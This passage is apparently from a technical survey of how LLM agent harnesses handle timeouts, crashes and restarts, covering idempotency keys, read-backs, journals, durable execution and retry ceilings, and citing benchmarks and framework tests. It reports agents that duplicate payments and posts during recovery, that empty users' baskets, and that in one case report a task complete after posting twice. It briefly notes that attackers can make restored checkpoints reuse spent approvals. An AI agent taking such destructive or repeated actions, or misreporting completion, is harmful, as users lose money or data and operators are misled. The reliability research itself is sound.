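| Writes required by the task that also matched | 250 | 254 | 254 |
| Episodes containing such required writes | 30 | 30 | 30 |

A content key would therefore have caught most of the harmful writes, and in about half of the harmful recoveries it would have caught all of them. The strict version missed a case where the agent kept creating the same address under new names.

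But the same keys would also have blocked legitimate work in 30 episodes, 23 of which involved no harm. In a typical case, the agent added a product to the basket, emptied the basket after the shop rejected the order, and then needed to add the product again. All of these required writes went to two functions that manage the basket. An operator who knew this could exempt those two functions, but duplicate writes to them would then go through.

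These estimates come from recorded runs that did not use content keys. An agent whose call was refused might have changed the arguments and tried again, as the model in the pilot did with its identifiers, so the estimated share of harm caught is an upper limit.

### Keeping one key for one operation

The simplest way to keep a key stable is to prevent the model from writing the call again. If the harness has saved the refund request with its key, it can resend that exact request after a timeout or crash and give the model the result. *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* recommends a similar approach, in which the harness fixes one key for each intended action and overrides any new key the model supplies on a retry.

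*Idempotency Is Not Recovery* tested a version of this design. The harness gave each action an identifier and hashed that identifier with the arguments to form the key, which the outside service enforced. In 200 crashes and repeated requests, the full system produced no repeated effects, while each of three simpler systems produced 117. The trials reused saved model responses, so the request never changed between attempts. The results support resending a saved request, but the trials did not test what happens when the model writes a new one.

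When the model has rewritten a whole program, resending is not enough, because the harness must also decide which new call matches which old one. The best solution is often to name the operation using details of the task. A developer at the shop could build the refund's key from the complaint number and the item number, so the key would stay the same even if the model rearranged its code or reworded its note. A refund for a second broken item would get a different key. If the same key arrived with a different amount, the service would return an error.

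Jiang and colleagues point out that the harness cannot verify names of this kind. If the model enters the wrong item number, the key will be wrong too. The harness should therefore take the complaint's number from the ticket that started the run and check the item against the order where it can. Developers also have to define the name separately for each operation, which is manageable for a refund but not for an agent that writes arbitrary programs. For those agents, a key based on position is a reasonable fallback, and a content match should be treated as a reason to stop and check, not as proof of a repeat.

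### Harm that keys do not prevent

A key can stop an operation from happening twice, but it can't stop one that was wrong the first time. Of the harmful AppWorld recoveries, 20 duplicated an operation, 4 destroyed existing data, and 6 made a new, incorrect change. Some of the destructive recoveries emptied a shopping basket that the user had filled before the run began. One of the incorrect changes saved an address with the text of a message in place of the street. In each of the 6 recoveries with incorrect changes, no content key would have matched every harmful write, because the wrong order or record was the first of its kind.

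Monitoring for repeated calls has the same limitation. Trofimov and Novikov tested a rule that raised an alarm when an agent, right after a failure, called a function it had already used successfully to create or add something. The rule detected 75% of the duplications but only 41% of all 51 harmful recoveries in the sample, including those where the database could not confirm a partial execution. Among models released in 2025 and 2026, it detected 15% of the harmful recoveries. Trofimov and Novikov recommend comparing the state of the outside service with what the task asked for, and limiting what an agent may write during a recovery.

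The mix of harms may be quite different outside the shopping app. That app dominates the confirmed cases, partly because the database snapshots covered the file, mail and payment apps less completely. A single setup of gpt-oss-20b supplied 77 of the 143 cases with a clear outcome. Only 4 of its 11 harmful recoveries were duplications, compared with 15 of the 17 harmful recoveries from three older models. Only 9 of the 200 sampled episodes came from models released in 2026. Some of the incorrect changes may have been ordinary planning errors that would have occurred without any failure.

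The labels are fairly reliable. Two language models labelled each episode separately and agreed on whether it contained a harmful action in 169 of 200. One of the researchers reviewed the disagreements and every harmful case. The same researcher then labelled 60 of the episodes on which the models had fully agreed, without seeing the models' labels, and reached the same result in 59.

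## Checking whether an action happened, and the limits of checking

The shop's current payment service does not support keys, so after a timeout the harness must check whether the refund happened before sending another. The usual method is a read-back, in which the harness queries the service for the effect of the earlier call and repeats the call only if the effect is absent.

### Reading back the refund

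The query has to find this particular refund. If the harness checks only whether the order has any refund, it may find the $20 that a colleague paid back last week for late delivery and wrongly record the $150 as paid. Adding the amount to the query helps, but it can't distinguish between two $150 refunds owed for two broken items. If the service lets callers attach a searchable note to a refund, the harness can include the complaint and item numbers in the note on the first attempt and search for them afterwards.

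Even a precise query can be sent too early. Suppose the harness sends the refund at 12:00:00, times out at 12:00:30 and queries the service a second later.

| Case | What happens to the first request | What the query finds | What the harness does | Customer ends up with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lost reply | Takes effect at 12:00:01 | The refund | Moves on | $150 |
| Lost request | Never arrives | Nothing | Sends the refund again | $150 |
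| Stale read | Takes effect at 12:00:01, but the query reads a copy that is two minutes old | Nothing | Sends the refund again | $300 |
| Late commit | Sits in a queue and takes effect at 12:01:30 | Nothing | Sends the refund again | $300 |

In the last three cases the harness gets a timeout and then an empty list, but resending is right only if the request was lost. The harness can avoid a stale read by waiting out the lag, if the service states how long that is. The late commit is harder to handle because the refund does not yet exist at 12:00:31, so even an up-to-date answer would be just as misleading.

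### Building the check into the tool

*Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (Mansoor, Phadke and Rana, 2026) describes a wrapper around each tool that performs the read-back, so the model does not have to initiate it. After a timeout or another ambiguous result, the wrapper pauses and then checks whether the action happened. If the check returns "true", the wrapper reports success. If it returns "false", the wrapper sends the call again with the same idempotency key. If it returns "unknown", perhaps because the service's data is not yet up to date, the wrapper pauses and checks again.

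The check has to cover the whole intended result. A service may create an invoice row and fail before filling in the amount, and a check that only looks for the row would still pass. The request alone does not show what counts as done, so a developer has to write a check for each operation.

In the published procedure, the wrapper reports a failure if the answer is still "unknown" when the attempts run out. This is risky because a model that receives "failure" may well send the call again. Reporting the outcome as unknown would be safer.

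The researchers tested the wrapper on Gemini Flash-Lite, a small Google model, in 300 simulated runs across two tasks. The first was to create a customer record, activate it and send a single welcome message. The second was to record an invoice. At the highest of three fault levels, where calls had a 35% chance of timing out after the request was sent, the wrapper reduced the share of runs with a duplicate from 72% to 20% on the first task and from 76% to 20% on the second.

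That comparison flatters the wrapper, because the prompt for the unwrapped agent told it to retry failed calls without checking and to leave out keys. A separate trial on the customer task is more informative about where the gain came from:

| Method | Runs completed | Runs with a duplicate |
|---|---|---|
| Retry without checking | about 58% | about 42% |
| Check, never retry | about 80% | about 20% |
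| Check, then retry if the effect is absent | about 72% | about 28% |

Mansoor and colleagues regard the last two methods as comparable, so most of the benefit seems to come from leaving alone the calls that had already worked.

### Why checking cannot always work

Li defines two hidden outcomes as observation-equivalent for a given reply if the reply is equally likely under both, and if every query made before the effect becomes visible returns the same result under both. After a timeout, a lost request and a request still in flight are observation-equivalent. A request that has already taken effect is also equivalent to them until the effect shows up in the service's data.

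Li's first proposition is that a policy that relies only on observation and always completes the task must sometimes duplicate it, unless something limits how long a request can stay in flight. The proof concerns operations like the shop's refund, which take no key and act on every request. Here λ is the lag before an effect shows up in a query, and time starts at the original request.

1. Take any policy that acts only on what it observes. Suppose that when the original request is lost, the policy always completes the task within some time T.
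2. If the original is lost, only a second request can produce the refund. The policy must therefore send one by time T.
3. Now suppose that the original is merely slow and takes effect after a delay longer than T + λ.
4. Up to time T, every query returns the same answer as it would if the request had been lost. The policy has seen nothing different, so it sends the second request here too.
5. The original then takes effect, and the customer has $300.

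A policy that makes some of its choices at random does no better, because it makes them with the same probabilities whether the request is lost or just slow enough to look lost. If it resends nine times in ten when the request is lost, it also resends nine times in ten when the request is that slow. It can therefore reduce duplicates only by leaving some refunds unpaid.

A known limit on the delay removes the problem. If no request can take effect more than a time Δ after the harness sends it, the harness can wait until Δ + λ has passed and then query. Suppose the payment service discards any refund request it has not carried out within two minutes, and its list of refunds lags by 30 seconds. A query two and a half minutes after the request was sent will show whether the refund happened. The harness has to save the time of sending so that a restarted process can work out how much longer to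 wait. If the restart took ten minutes, the process can query immediately. However, few services document such a limit.

Idempotency keys remove the need for such a limit. Li's second proposition, the result from the previous section about resending with the same key, also covers requests that are delivered twice. It covers partly executed requests too, if the service resumes an interrupted batch where it stopped. The first proposition also doesn't apply to conditional operations. Without a limit, a key or a condition, an agent can rule out duplicates only if some tasks are allowed to stop unfinished or wait for a person.

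### How agents respond to hidden outcomes

According to Li, Sun's *Did It Happen?* (2026) compared pairs of timeouts that looked identical, although one request had committed and the other had not. Across 81 software engineering templates, five models retried blindly about half the time unless they had a status query or a stable key. The study did not cover lagging reads or partly completed requests.

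Li adopted the pairing for a larger benchmark, LIMBO, the sandbox used for the timeout results given earlier. Its six services handle social media posts, billing, tickets, email, a database and software deployments, and its twelve task templates include announcing a release and billing several customers. The services deliberately differ in what they support. Only two of their eleven kinds of non-idempotent write accept a key, sent emails can take two minutes to appear in the Sent folder, and one social platform has no way to list posts.

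In most episodes the test software injects one fault at the service, then grades the agent against a ledger of everything the services did. A double charge counts as a duplicate even if the agent later refunds it. Eight of the twelve fault modes hide the outcome or misrepresent it:

| What the agent sees | What actually happens | What gives exactly one effect |
|---|---|---|
| Timeout | The request never executes | Check, then resend |
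| Timeout | The request executes, but the reply is lost | Check, then move on |
| Timeout | The request executes after 90 seconds | Resend with the same key, or wait and ask a person |
| Timeout | The request executes after 40 seconds to two hours | Resend with the same key |
| Server error | The request never executes | Check, then resend |
| Server error | The request executes | Check, then move on |
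| Timeout on a batch | The first half executes | Check, then send only the missing rows |
| Success | The request arrives twice and executes twice | Send a key with the first attempt |

The other four are a brief unavailability, a rate limit, a longer outage and a renamed field. In these cases, the error is accurate and the action has not happened. Li ran 25,930 episodes with nine models, a minimal harness and three production harnesses: GitHub Copilot CLI, Hermes and Codex CLI.

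Six stronger models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, duplicated the write in only 0.5% of episodes with a lost reply, because they nearly always checked before acting. They duplicated it in 8% of episodes where a server error concealed a success. For two weaker models, the figures were 18% and 47%. One of them, GPT-5.4 mini, simply sent an email again after the mail service returned a server error.

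The stronger models failed in 56% of episodes with late commits, where an action takes effect after a delay. In one, Claude Opus 5.5 was posting a release announcement to LinkedIn when the call timed out. It listed the recent posts, found no announcement and posted it again. It then listed the posts again, finished the other steps and reported the task complete. The first announcement appeared 90 seconds after the original request.

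Agents that waited before resending did no better, usually because they allowed for the read lag but not for the delay before the request took effect. All 123 that paused for at least a minute produced a duplicate, and nearly all of these were using services with lagging reads. Suppose an email request times out after 30 seconds but takes effect after 90. With a two-minute read lag, the email may not appear in the Sent folder until 210 seconds after the request. An agent that waits two minutes from the timeout checks at 150 seconds, finds nothing and sends a second email.

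Requests delivered twice caused duplicates in 74% of the stronger models' episodes, and the weaker models did about as badly. The agent sees an ordinary success, so nothing prompts it to check, and a check could reveal the duplicate only after it had been created.

Model quality therefore matters for some faults and very little for others. Li measured how much of the explained variation in duplicates came from the model and how much from the service's contract, meaning what the service accepts and lets callers read. When an immediate read-back could show whether the action had happened, the model accounted for 53% and the contract for 30%. When it could not, the model accounted for only 8% and the contract for 81%. This analysis was not in the original plan, but its result agrees with the proof.

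Every task ended with a request to perform each action exactly once, which also helped the agents avoid duplicates. Without that sentence, the duplicate rate rose from 12% to 22% on faults that a read-back could resolve, mostly among weaker models, and from 58% to 71% on late commits. In a separate test, removing the statements about lag from the tool descriptions raised the duplicate rate from 22% to 34%. Operators can easily add both kinds of text where they are missing.

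Agents did not appear to take extra care when an action was irreversible. After an ambiguous fault, they sent emails and comments again without checking in 9.6% of episodes and repeated reversible writes without checking in 6.3%, a difference that could be due to chance.

### When there is nothing to read

After faults in which the write took effect or would do so later, the stronger models duplicated 13% of writes to services that offer no read-back. They duplicated a larger share of the non-idempotent writes that they could check: 28% when up-to-date data was available and 31% when only lagging data was.

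When the agents had no way to check whether an action had happened, they asked the simulated human operator in 87% of episodes. When they could check, they usually did so and trusted the result, even though a request could still be pending when the check returned an empty list.

The finding shows that an agent should treat an empty result as "unknown" for as long as the original request could still arrive, but it does not mean that a service should remove its read-back. LIMBO's operator can inspect what really happened, always answers truthfully and takes 15 simulated minutes to reply, by which time a request delayed by 90 seconds has taken effect. A real colleague who checked the same list as early as the agent did would make the same mistake. The 13% also rests on a narrow set of tasks, because only one endpoint in the benchmark lacks a read-back.

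For tools that provide no way to check whether an action happened, Loop & Retry's developer guide *The timeout that might have worked* (2026) recommends keeping a reconciliation record. The shop could log the uncertain refund and compare it with the payment service's next statement. The customer would wait longer, but the statement would show whether the refund went through.

### How long to wait

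Li also tested whether a harness could make up for the agents' poor timing. When an agent tried to resend a write with an unknown outcome, the harness held the request until a set time plus the read lag had passed since the original. It then checked for the write's effect and sent the request only if the effect was absent. The table gives the share of episodes in which every required action happened exactly once, and the average episode length in simulated minutes.

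| Policy | Original delayed by 90 seconds | Original delayed by 40 seconds to two hours |
|---|---|---|
| Agent alone | 39% (2.9 min) | 34% (2.8 min) |
| Wait 1 minute | 43% (3.2 min) | 42% (2.9 min) |
| Wait 2 minutes | 99% (3.8 min) | Not tested |
| Wait 5 minutes | 99% (6.2 min) | 67% (6.1 min) |
| Wait 1 hour | Not tested | 84% (49.9 min) |
| Keys on every write, agent alone | 91% (0.9 min) | 92% (0.9 min) |

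When the delay is short and predictable, waiting slightly longer than it works very well, and better than using keys, because agents sometimes fail to attach a key to the first attempt. When delays vary widely, waiting an hour still gives the wrong result in one episode in six, since only 82% of the delays are shorter than an hour. The percentages depend on the distribution Li chose, but if the delay has no upper limit, any finite wait will miss some requests.

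An extra hour before a refund may be acceptable to the shop. An agent that pages an engineer about an outage can't wait that long, and a second page does little harm, so it should probably resend the page.

### Retries and checks outside the model

Some client libraries retry failed calls automatically, before any error reaches the model. When Li imitated this with up to three hidden retries after timeouts, server errors and rate limits, the share of episodes with exactly-once success fell from 72% to 50%. After a lost reply, the library resent the request before the model could check whether the first one had succeeded. Developers should therefore turn off automatic retries for any write that is unsafe to repeat, including retries in libraries that the harness calls indirectly.

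Moving the check into the harness did little for strong models. Li rebuilt Mansoor and colleagues' wrapper, which checks whether an action happened before retrying it, and tested it with four models. Exactly-once success rose from 59% to 62% for the weakest model and changed by at most one percentage point for the others. The original test found much larger gains, but it compared the wrapper with an agent that was told not to check, while most of the agents in Li's test already checked.

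A more complex guard also attached keys where the service accepted them, checked again after the read lag and blocked repeats that it could not verify. It raised the weakest model's success rate from 59% to 76%, but made GPT-6 Sol, a strong OpenAI model, slightly worse. The guard's messages stated that an outcome was unknown and that the guard would verify before any identical retry. With the guard, GPT-6 Sol asked the operator in 3% of late-commit episodes instead of 12%, and checked and resent in 88% instead of 59%. Its duplicate rate rose from 50% to 71% because the guard could not detect requests still in flight either.

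Li attributes this change to the guard's message promising verification. This explanation is plausible but not fully established, because the trial that removed the message tested the two models that benefited most from the guard, not GPT-6 Sol. A harness can avoid the risk by reporting the outcome to the model as unknown, without promising to resolve it.

Even perfect information on the client's side would not have prevented every duplicate. Li gave one version of the harness access to the true outcome, including requests still in flight, and it reached 87%. Nearly all its remaining duplicates came from requests that the network delivered twice to services without keys.

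The choice of harness made little difference to the duplicate rate, which was between 26% and 30% for all three production harnesses and the minimal one. They ran with the same opening instructions and, where possible, only LIMBO's tools. This setup may have hidden some differences between them.

### Keys on every write

In a final variation, Li made every non-idempotent write accept a key and mentioned this in the tool descriptions. Agents attached keys in 98% of episodes without further prompting, and the overall duplicate rate fell from 28% to 4%. The table shows the rates for four models combined.

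| Fault | Few keys, agent alone | Few keys, with guard | Keys on every write, agent alone | Keys on every write, with guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reply lost | 9% | 0% | 4% | 0% |
| Server error after the write executed | 21% | 0% | 6% | 0% |
| Late commit | 61% | 68% | 9% | 7% |
| Batch partly executed | 25% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Request delivered twice | 74% | 74% | 7% | 0% |

The guard alone handles faults that a read-back can resolve, but it needs keys to handle late commits and double deliveries. With the guard and keys together, exactly-once success reached 99%. When Li repeated the test in all four harnesses with one model, GPT-5.6 Sol, keys on every write eliminated the model's duplicates even without the guard.

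Keys helped much less in the AppWorld pilot because the agents there recovered differently. After a timeout, a LIMBO agent repeats one call and can copy the earlier request and its key from the conversation. The AppWorld agent rewrote whole blocks of code and could assign new identifiers to operations that had already finished. LIMBO's faults also affect correct requests, so preventing a second execution is enough, whereas some of the AppWorld writes were wrong the first time. The pilot used one small open model, which may also explain part of the difference.

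The faults in LIMBO interrupt a call while the agent keeps running, so its results apply more directly to timeouts than to restarts, which can leave the agent without part of the conversation.

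## Checkpoints, journals and what a restart runs again

Harnesses keep two main kinds of record. A checkpoint is a copy of the agent's state at one moment, including the conversation and the results so far. After a restart, a harness that uses checkpoints loads the latest one and reruns everything that came after it. A journal lists each intended call and its result. A harness that uses a journal reruns the work from the beginning, but takes the results of finished calls from the journal instead of making those calls again.

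### The refund under each record

Suppose the harness saves one checkpoint after the agent looks up the order and the next only after the agent closes the ticket. The payment service still does not accept keys. The table compares this harness with one that keeps a journal of every call.

| When the process dies | Restart from the checkpoint | Restart from the journal |
|---|---|---|
| Before the harness records its intention to refund | Makes the refund and finishes correctly | Makes the refund and finishes correctly |
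| After it records the intention, before the request leaves | Makes the refund and finishes correctly | Finds an intention to refund but no result |
| After the refund, before the harness saves the result | Refunds the customer twice | Finds an intention to refund but no result |
| After the harness saves the refund's result | Refunds the customer twice | Skips the refund and sends the email |
| After the email goes out, before the harness saves the result | Repeats the refund and the email | Skips the refund, then finds an intention to email but no result |
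| After the harness saves the email's result | Repeats the refund and the email | Closes the ticket |

Restarting from the checkpoint causes duplicates in four of the six cases. Restarting from the journal causes none, as long as the harness doesn't automatically repeat a call that has no recorded result. But two different crashes around the refund leave identical journals, and the customer has received the money after only one of them.

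A harness that saves a checkpoint after every call will not repeat calls whose results it has saved. But if it crashes after issuing a refund and before saving the result, it will issue a second refund when it restarts. If the harness records its intention in a journal before sending the request, it can at least tell after a restart that the request may have gone out.

Saving before acting does not solve the problem either. If the harness marks the refund as done before sending it, a crash in between leaves the customer unpaid. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Safe to Resume?*, tested both orders on 96 workflows that made payments, sent messages or changed resources. They interrupted each workflow between the action and the save, then let the framework recover. Recovery went wrong in 90 cases when the action came first and in 93 when the save came first. These results do not measure how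 often such failures happen in practice, because every interruption was placed between the two steps.

### Durable execution

Some systems build the journal into the runtime, an approach called durable execution. Prakash (2026), in *Long-horizon agents and durable execution*, describes an agent that keeps a manufacturer's parts in stock. It collects quotes, waits two days for a manager to approve the price, places the order and waits three weeks for the goods. Its process may well restart in that time. The runtime records the result of each step that involves the outside world. After a failure, it runs the program again from the top, using the recorded results to skip completed steps and rebuild the program's state.

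For the complaints agent, queries to the model are also steps. Suppose the process dies after the harness has saved the refund's result. On the second run, the program receives the saved response when it reaches the query that led to the refund, and the saved "refunded $150" when it reaches the refund. It continues this way until it reaches a step with no saved result, then runs normally. The harness does not query the model again about finished work, so the model cannot choose a different refund.

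Replay works only if the program takes the same path each time, so anything that could vary, such as a model's response, a random number or the time of day, has to come from a recorded step. Developers can easily miss that this includes idempotency keys. *Idempotency and retries*, in AWS's documentation for its durable execution toolkit, warns developers to generate the key inside a step, because a key generated outside one changes on every replay. *Activity Definition*, from Temporal, which makes another durable execution engine, suggests combining the run's identifier with the step's, so that the key stays the same across retries but differs between runs.

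Durable execution does not guarantee that a step runs exactly once. Temporal uses the term "activities" for steps that deal with the outside world, and guarantees only that they run at least once. Temporal's *What is idempotency?* explains that an activity can fail after part of its work has taken effect, and recommends making activities idempotent. If a Temporal worker made the shop's refund and crashed before reporting it, Temporal would by default run the refund again.

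AWS's toolkit lets developers choose what happens to a step interrupted by a crash. By default, the toolkit runs the step without waiting for its start record to be saved, and runs it again after a crash. In the stricter mode, the toolkit saves the start record before running the step. After a crash, it raises an error instead of repeating the step, and the program can respond by querying the payment service.

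The stricter mode's guarantee applies to each attempt separately, so a retry policy can still run the step again. AWS tells developers to turn retries off as well. The step then runs at most once, not "exactly once end-to-end" as AWS promises. If the process dies after saving the start record but before sending the refund, the refund is never sent, and the program still has to handle the error.

A planned restart can cause a different problem, because it often installs new code. *Agent checkpointing is far from production-grade resiliency* (van Dongen, 2026) gives the example of a tool that scores transactions for fraud from 0 to 10, and a new version that scores them from 0 to 100. If an agent records a 10 under the old version and resumes under the new one, it will mistake the highest fraud score for a low one. Van Dongen, whose company Restate sells a durable execution engine, recommends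 that each run finish on the code version it started with. However, this prevents runs already under way from receiving bug fixes.

### An intention without a result

The restarted harness needs a rule for calls that have an intention in the journal but no result. *Agent libOS* distinguishes three crash cases, which also determine what happens to any one-time approval the call needed. Before sending a request, its runtime saves the intention and reserves the approval in one database transaction, so a crash cannot leave one without the other.

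| What the runtime finds after a crash | What it does with the call | What happens to the approval |
|---|---|---|
| No intention | Treats the call as never sent | It remains available |
| An intention, and proof that sending had not begun | Drops the call | The runtime releases it for use |
| An intention, and sending may have begun | Marks the outcome as unknown and does not resend | The runtime treats it as spent |

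A missing reply always belongs in the last row. The runtime can then query the payment service for a receipt only if a developer has supplied a check for that kind of call. Otherwise the outcome stays unknown, and the task can appear to the operator as needing attention.

This rule treats some unsent requests as unknown. If the process stops after sending becomes possible but before it sends anything, a person may have to investigate a refund that never happened. That delay is usually acceptable for a payment because it helps avoid a duplicate, but it would be wasteful for a lookup.

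Earendil's *Pi Durable* (2026), an experimental package for building long-running agents, reruns a tool call cut off by a restart if the call is safe to repeat. Otherwise, it sends the model a message that the call was interrupted. As after a timeout, the message should present the outcome as unknown, not as a failure.

Developers can also add durable execution to an existing harness. Vercel's *Making every harness durable* introduces a package that logs completed model and tool calls for Codex, Claude Code and other coding agents. If an agent's process dies while waiting for tests to finish, a new process reads the completed results from the log and continues.

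### What runs again after a pause

An agent can repeat an action after a planned pause even if nothing has crashed. LangGraph, a widely used agent framework, represents an agent as a graph of steps called nodes. A node can call the `interrupt` function to pause and wait for a person's answer. Once the person answers, according to LangChain, the company that makes LangGraph, the framework restarts the node from its beginning, not from the line where it paused.

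Suppose one node refunds the customer $150 and then asks a manager to approve the wording of the email. When the manager approves it, LangGraph runs the node again from the start, and the node refunds the customer a second time. When it reaches the approval request again, it receives the manager's answer and continues to the email.

LangChain advises developers to put side effects after the pause or in a separate node, and to make side effects idempotent if they must run before the pause. It also warns against a loop inside one node that keeps asking until the person gives a valid answer. The first resume replays one round, the second replays two, and so on.

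Developers also have to keep a node's questions in the same order every time it runs, because LangGraph matches answers to questions by position. Suppose a node first asks whether to make the refund and then whether to send the email. If the restarted code skips the refund question, perhaps because a condition has changed, LangGraph applies the manager's answer about the refund to the email question.

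Moving the refund after the pause prevents this duplicate, but a crash can still cause one. LangChain notes that if a node fails after an action but before finishing, a retry can repeat the action.

### When the model writes a different request

If a checkpoint was saved before the model made its decision, the restarted harness has to query the model again. The model may then choose a different action, or word the same one so differently that the service treats it as a new request.

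Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out in *ACRFence* that this can happen even at temperature zero, the setting meant to remove randomness from a model's output, because rounding differences in the graphics chips that run the model can change the text. They tested an agent that used the coding tool Claude Code with the open model Qwen3-32B to transfer money through a simulated bank, which recognised duplicates by their reference numbers. The bank made the transfer twice in all ten trials in which the harness restored a checkpoint from before the transfer, and made no duplicates in ten trials without a restore.

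The experiment shows that restoring the checkpoint caused the duplicates. It did not include a harness that saved the first request and resent it unchanged, so it doesn't measure how much of the problem such a harness would solve.

Zheng and colleagues also surveyed 12 agent frameworks and coding assistants. They found reports of side-effect problems for all 12, and none enforced exactly-once execution of tool calls. The reports describe tools that ran again on resume, emails sent twice and repeated charges. Not all the reports concern restarts; in one, undoing one coding agent's work also reverted the work of others. The survey shows that these problems are widespread among frameworks, but not how often they occur.

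To deal with rewritten requests, Zheng and colleagues propose logging every irreversible tool call. After a restore, a second model compares each new call with the log, ignoring details that change from run to run, such as reference numbers and timestamps. If the new call has the same purpose as a logged one, the agent receives the recorded response and the call does not run. If the purpose differs, the software shows the agent the earlier entry and blocks the call until the agent explicitly opens a new branch.

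In the shop example, a refund request that differed only in the wording of its note would return the saved result, "refunded $150". A request for a different amount would require a new branch. As with content keys, a legitimate refund for a second broken item could be mistaken for a repeat if the request does not identify the item. Zheng and colleagues did not test their design, and they acknowledge that the comparing model can make mistakes. The log also won't contain a response that never arrived, so the harness still has to check whether the action happened.

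*Resume Means Resume* (Khan, 2026) proves that a request for a new branch has to be marked as one. Suppose a manager's approval of a refund reaches the software twice. The second message may be a network duplicate, which should have no effect, or the manager may want to go back and run the step again in a new branch, which should produce another refund. If the two messages are identical, the software cannot distinguish these cases. Any fixed rule gets one of them wrong, and a random choice is wrong at least half the time in at least one of them. A request number or a "new branch" flag removes the ambiguity.

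### What a resume should guarantee

Khan sets out six properties that software should have when it resumes a run.

| Property | Requirement | What a failure could look like at the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Prefix continuation | The run continues from its last saved state | The agent starts again as if it had never read the complaint |
| Effect exactly-once | No effect happens twice in the same branch | The customer receives $300 |
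| Fork determinism | A new branch follows the new answer | The manager changes "yes" to "no", but the refund still goes out |
| Checkpoint validity | The software refuses to save malformed state | The harness saves a refund with no amount, and the run fails later |
| Consume-once | One approval permits one continuation | Two copies of an approval release two refunds |
| Recovery determinism | Identical records lead to identical recovery decisions | Two restarts from the same journal treat the refund differently |

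Khan adds two requirements. A caller must be able to mark a request as a new branch, and a run must eventually be able to finish. Without the second requirement, software that never resumed anything would satisfy all six properties.

Khan wrote a formal model of software that has the six properties and used a program to check every state the model could reach. The largest check covered 7.4 million states, and a separate computer-checked proof covers runs of any length. These results show that the six properties are compatible, but not that any actual framework has them. They also do not remove the gap between an effect happening and being recorded. Under Khan's rules, an effect whose reply is lost counts as having happened, and an idempotency key is relied on to make a retry safe.

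Khan then tested five frameworks, using versions current in July 2026. Most tests used short programs without a language model. Khan interrupted these programs at chosen points and counted their effects in a ledger outside the framework. Khan also ran a smaller set of tests on a sixth system, the durable execution engine DBOS.

| Software | Result |
|---|---|
| DBOS | Passed every test |
| LlamaIndex Workflows | Passed on all five properties tested with one way of pausing; the other way repeats earlier code, as its documentation warns |
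| AutoGen AgentChat | Passed on the three properties tested |
| pydantic-graph | Repeated nothing, but could not resume after a crash in the middle of a step |
| CrewAI | Repeated completed steps |
| LangGraph | Skipped recorded tasks after a pause but repeated them after a crash; also failed tests of new branches, malformed state and simultaneous approvals |

According to CrewAI's documentation, a restored run will resume "without re-running completed work". In Khan's test, however, a completed step ran again and its effect happened twice. The framework had rebuilt its saved state from the beginning, so the state still ended with the correct value, and a developer who checked only that state would have missed the duplicate.

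LangGraph repeated a task after a crash even though it had already saved the task's result. When Khan approved an action and then returned to the same checkpoint to give a different answer, LangGraph saved the second answer but acted on the first. This happened in all 80 live runs with two Claude models.

LangGraph ignored a duplicate approval that arrived after the run had finished, but acted on one that arrived while the approved step was still running. When 16 processes delivered the same approval at once, the action happened 16 times in each of ten repetitions. The risk lasts as long as the step runs, so a slow payment service would leave more time for duplicates to arrive. Khan wrote an add-on that claims the approval in a shared database before the step begins. In tests with two competing processes, it allowed one to run the step and refused the other.

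These results cover only particular features of particular versions. Khan tested LangGraph 1.2.9, and LangChain has since released at least version 1.2.12, so some of the faults may no longer be present. DBOS did better but took 2.9 to 5 times as long as LangGraph to respond to an approval, though this matters little when a refund has already waited an hour for a manager.

### Approvals and facts that come back

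Restoring a checkpoint also restores the permissions the agent had when the harness saved it. Suppose a manager approves one $150 refund. The harness saves a checkpoint, and then the agent makes the refund. If the harness later restores that checkpoint, the approval appears unused. Zheng and colleagues show that an attacker can provoke such failures, as do Wu and colleagues.

The record of spent approvals must therefore be kept where a restore cannot change it. In Zheng and colleagues' experiment, a service that checked only whether an approval was genuine accepted a spent one in both trials, while a service that kept its own list of spent approvals rejected every attempt to reuse one. *Agent libOS* applies the same principle to permissions. Restoring a checkpoint never brings back a withdrawn permission, and a new branch does not inherit one-time permissions.

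Facts can go out of date in the same way. Wu and colleagues describe an agent that saves a list of current employees who may receive sensitive documents. If someone leaves the company before the agent resumes, the restored list still includes them. LangChain recommends rereading prices, stock levels and policies after a long pause, before making any change that depends on them. A harness should do the same with permissions and recipients after any restart.

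Vague wording in the saved state makes these errors harder to notice. Wu and colleagues found 1,357 references in their agents' runs whose meaning depended on outside circumstances, most often "now" and "current state". If the complaints agent saves a note that the customer is "currently within the refund period", the note may be false by the time the agent resumes. If it saves the purchase date and the length of the refund period instead, the restarted agent can work out whether the customer still qualifies.

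## Retry ceilings

A harness that repeats failed calls also needs a rule for when to stop. A retry ceiling limits the number of automatic attempts, after which the work stops or goes to a person.

Agents need some retries. *Why Retrying Fails* (2026) cites a survey by the monitoring company Datadog in which 5% of calls to language models returned errors. If errors occur independently at that rate, a run of 100 model calls with no retries has a 0.6% chance of finishing without an error. Allowing up to three attempts per call raises the chance that every call succeeds to 98.8%.

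### What a ceiling cannot do

A retry ceiling ends loops that would otherwise run forever, limits the load and cost that one failing call can create, and forces a decision about the unfinished work. It does not make a retry safe, because it provides neither a key that prevents a second effect nor proof that the original call can never take effect. Liu and colleagues accept a retry only if one of these is present.

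Suppose every request takes effect, but the network loses each reply with probability q. The harness stops when a reply arrives or after n attempts. It makes a second attempt only if the first reply is missing, a third only if the first two are missing, and so on. The average number of executions is therefore

1 + q + q² + … + qⁿ⁻¹ = (1 − qⁿ)/(1 − q)

With q = 0.1, this gives:

| Ceiling (n) | Average executions | Chance of a duplicate | Chance that no reply arrives |
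|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0% | 10% |
| 2 | 1.10 | 10% | 1% |
| 4 | 1.11 | 10% | 0.01% |

Lowering the ceiling from four to two does not reduce the chance of a duplicate, because the first retry already creates one. The averages also don't show the worst case, in which an outage blocks every reply and the operation runs as many times as the ceiling allows. With a ceiling of four, the complaints agent would send the customer four identical emails. The payment service would stop at two refunds, but only because a third would bring the total refunded above the order's $400 value.

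Temporal's *Fixed Count of Retries* recommends a ceiling of one attempt for operations that are not idempotent. It also warns that if a worker crashes after the service acts but before Temporal records the result, Temporal does not repeat the call, and the program never gets its result. An agent that reaches this ceiling without a result should therefore check the service's state or ask a person, rather than report failure.

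### Which failures to retry

| Failure | Examples | What the harness should do |
|---|---|---|
| The action did not happen, but another attempt may work | The harness could not connect; the service refused the request because of a rate limit | Wait, then retry up to the ceiling |
| The same request will never work | Malformed request; missing permission; breach of a model provider's content policy | Stop at once and report the error |
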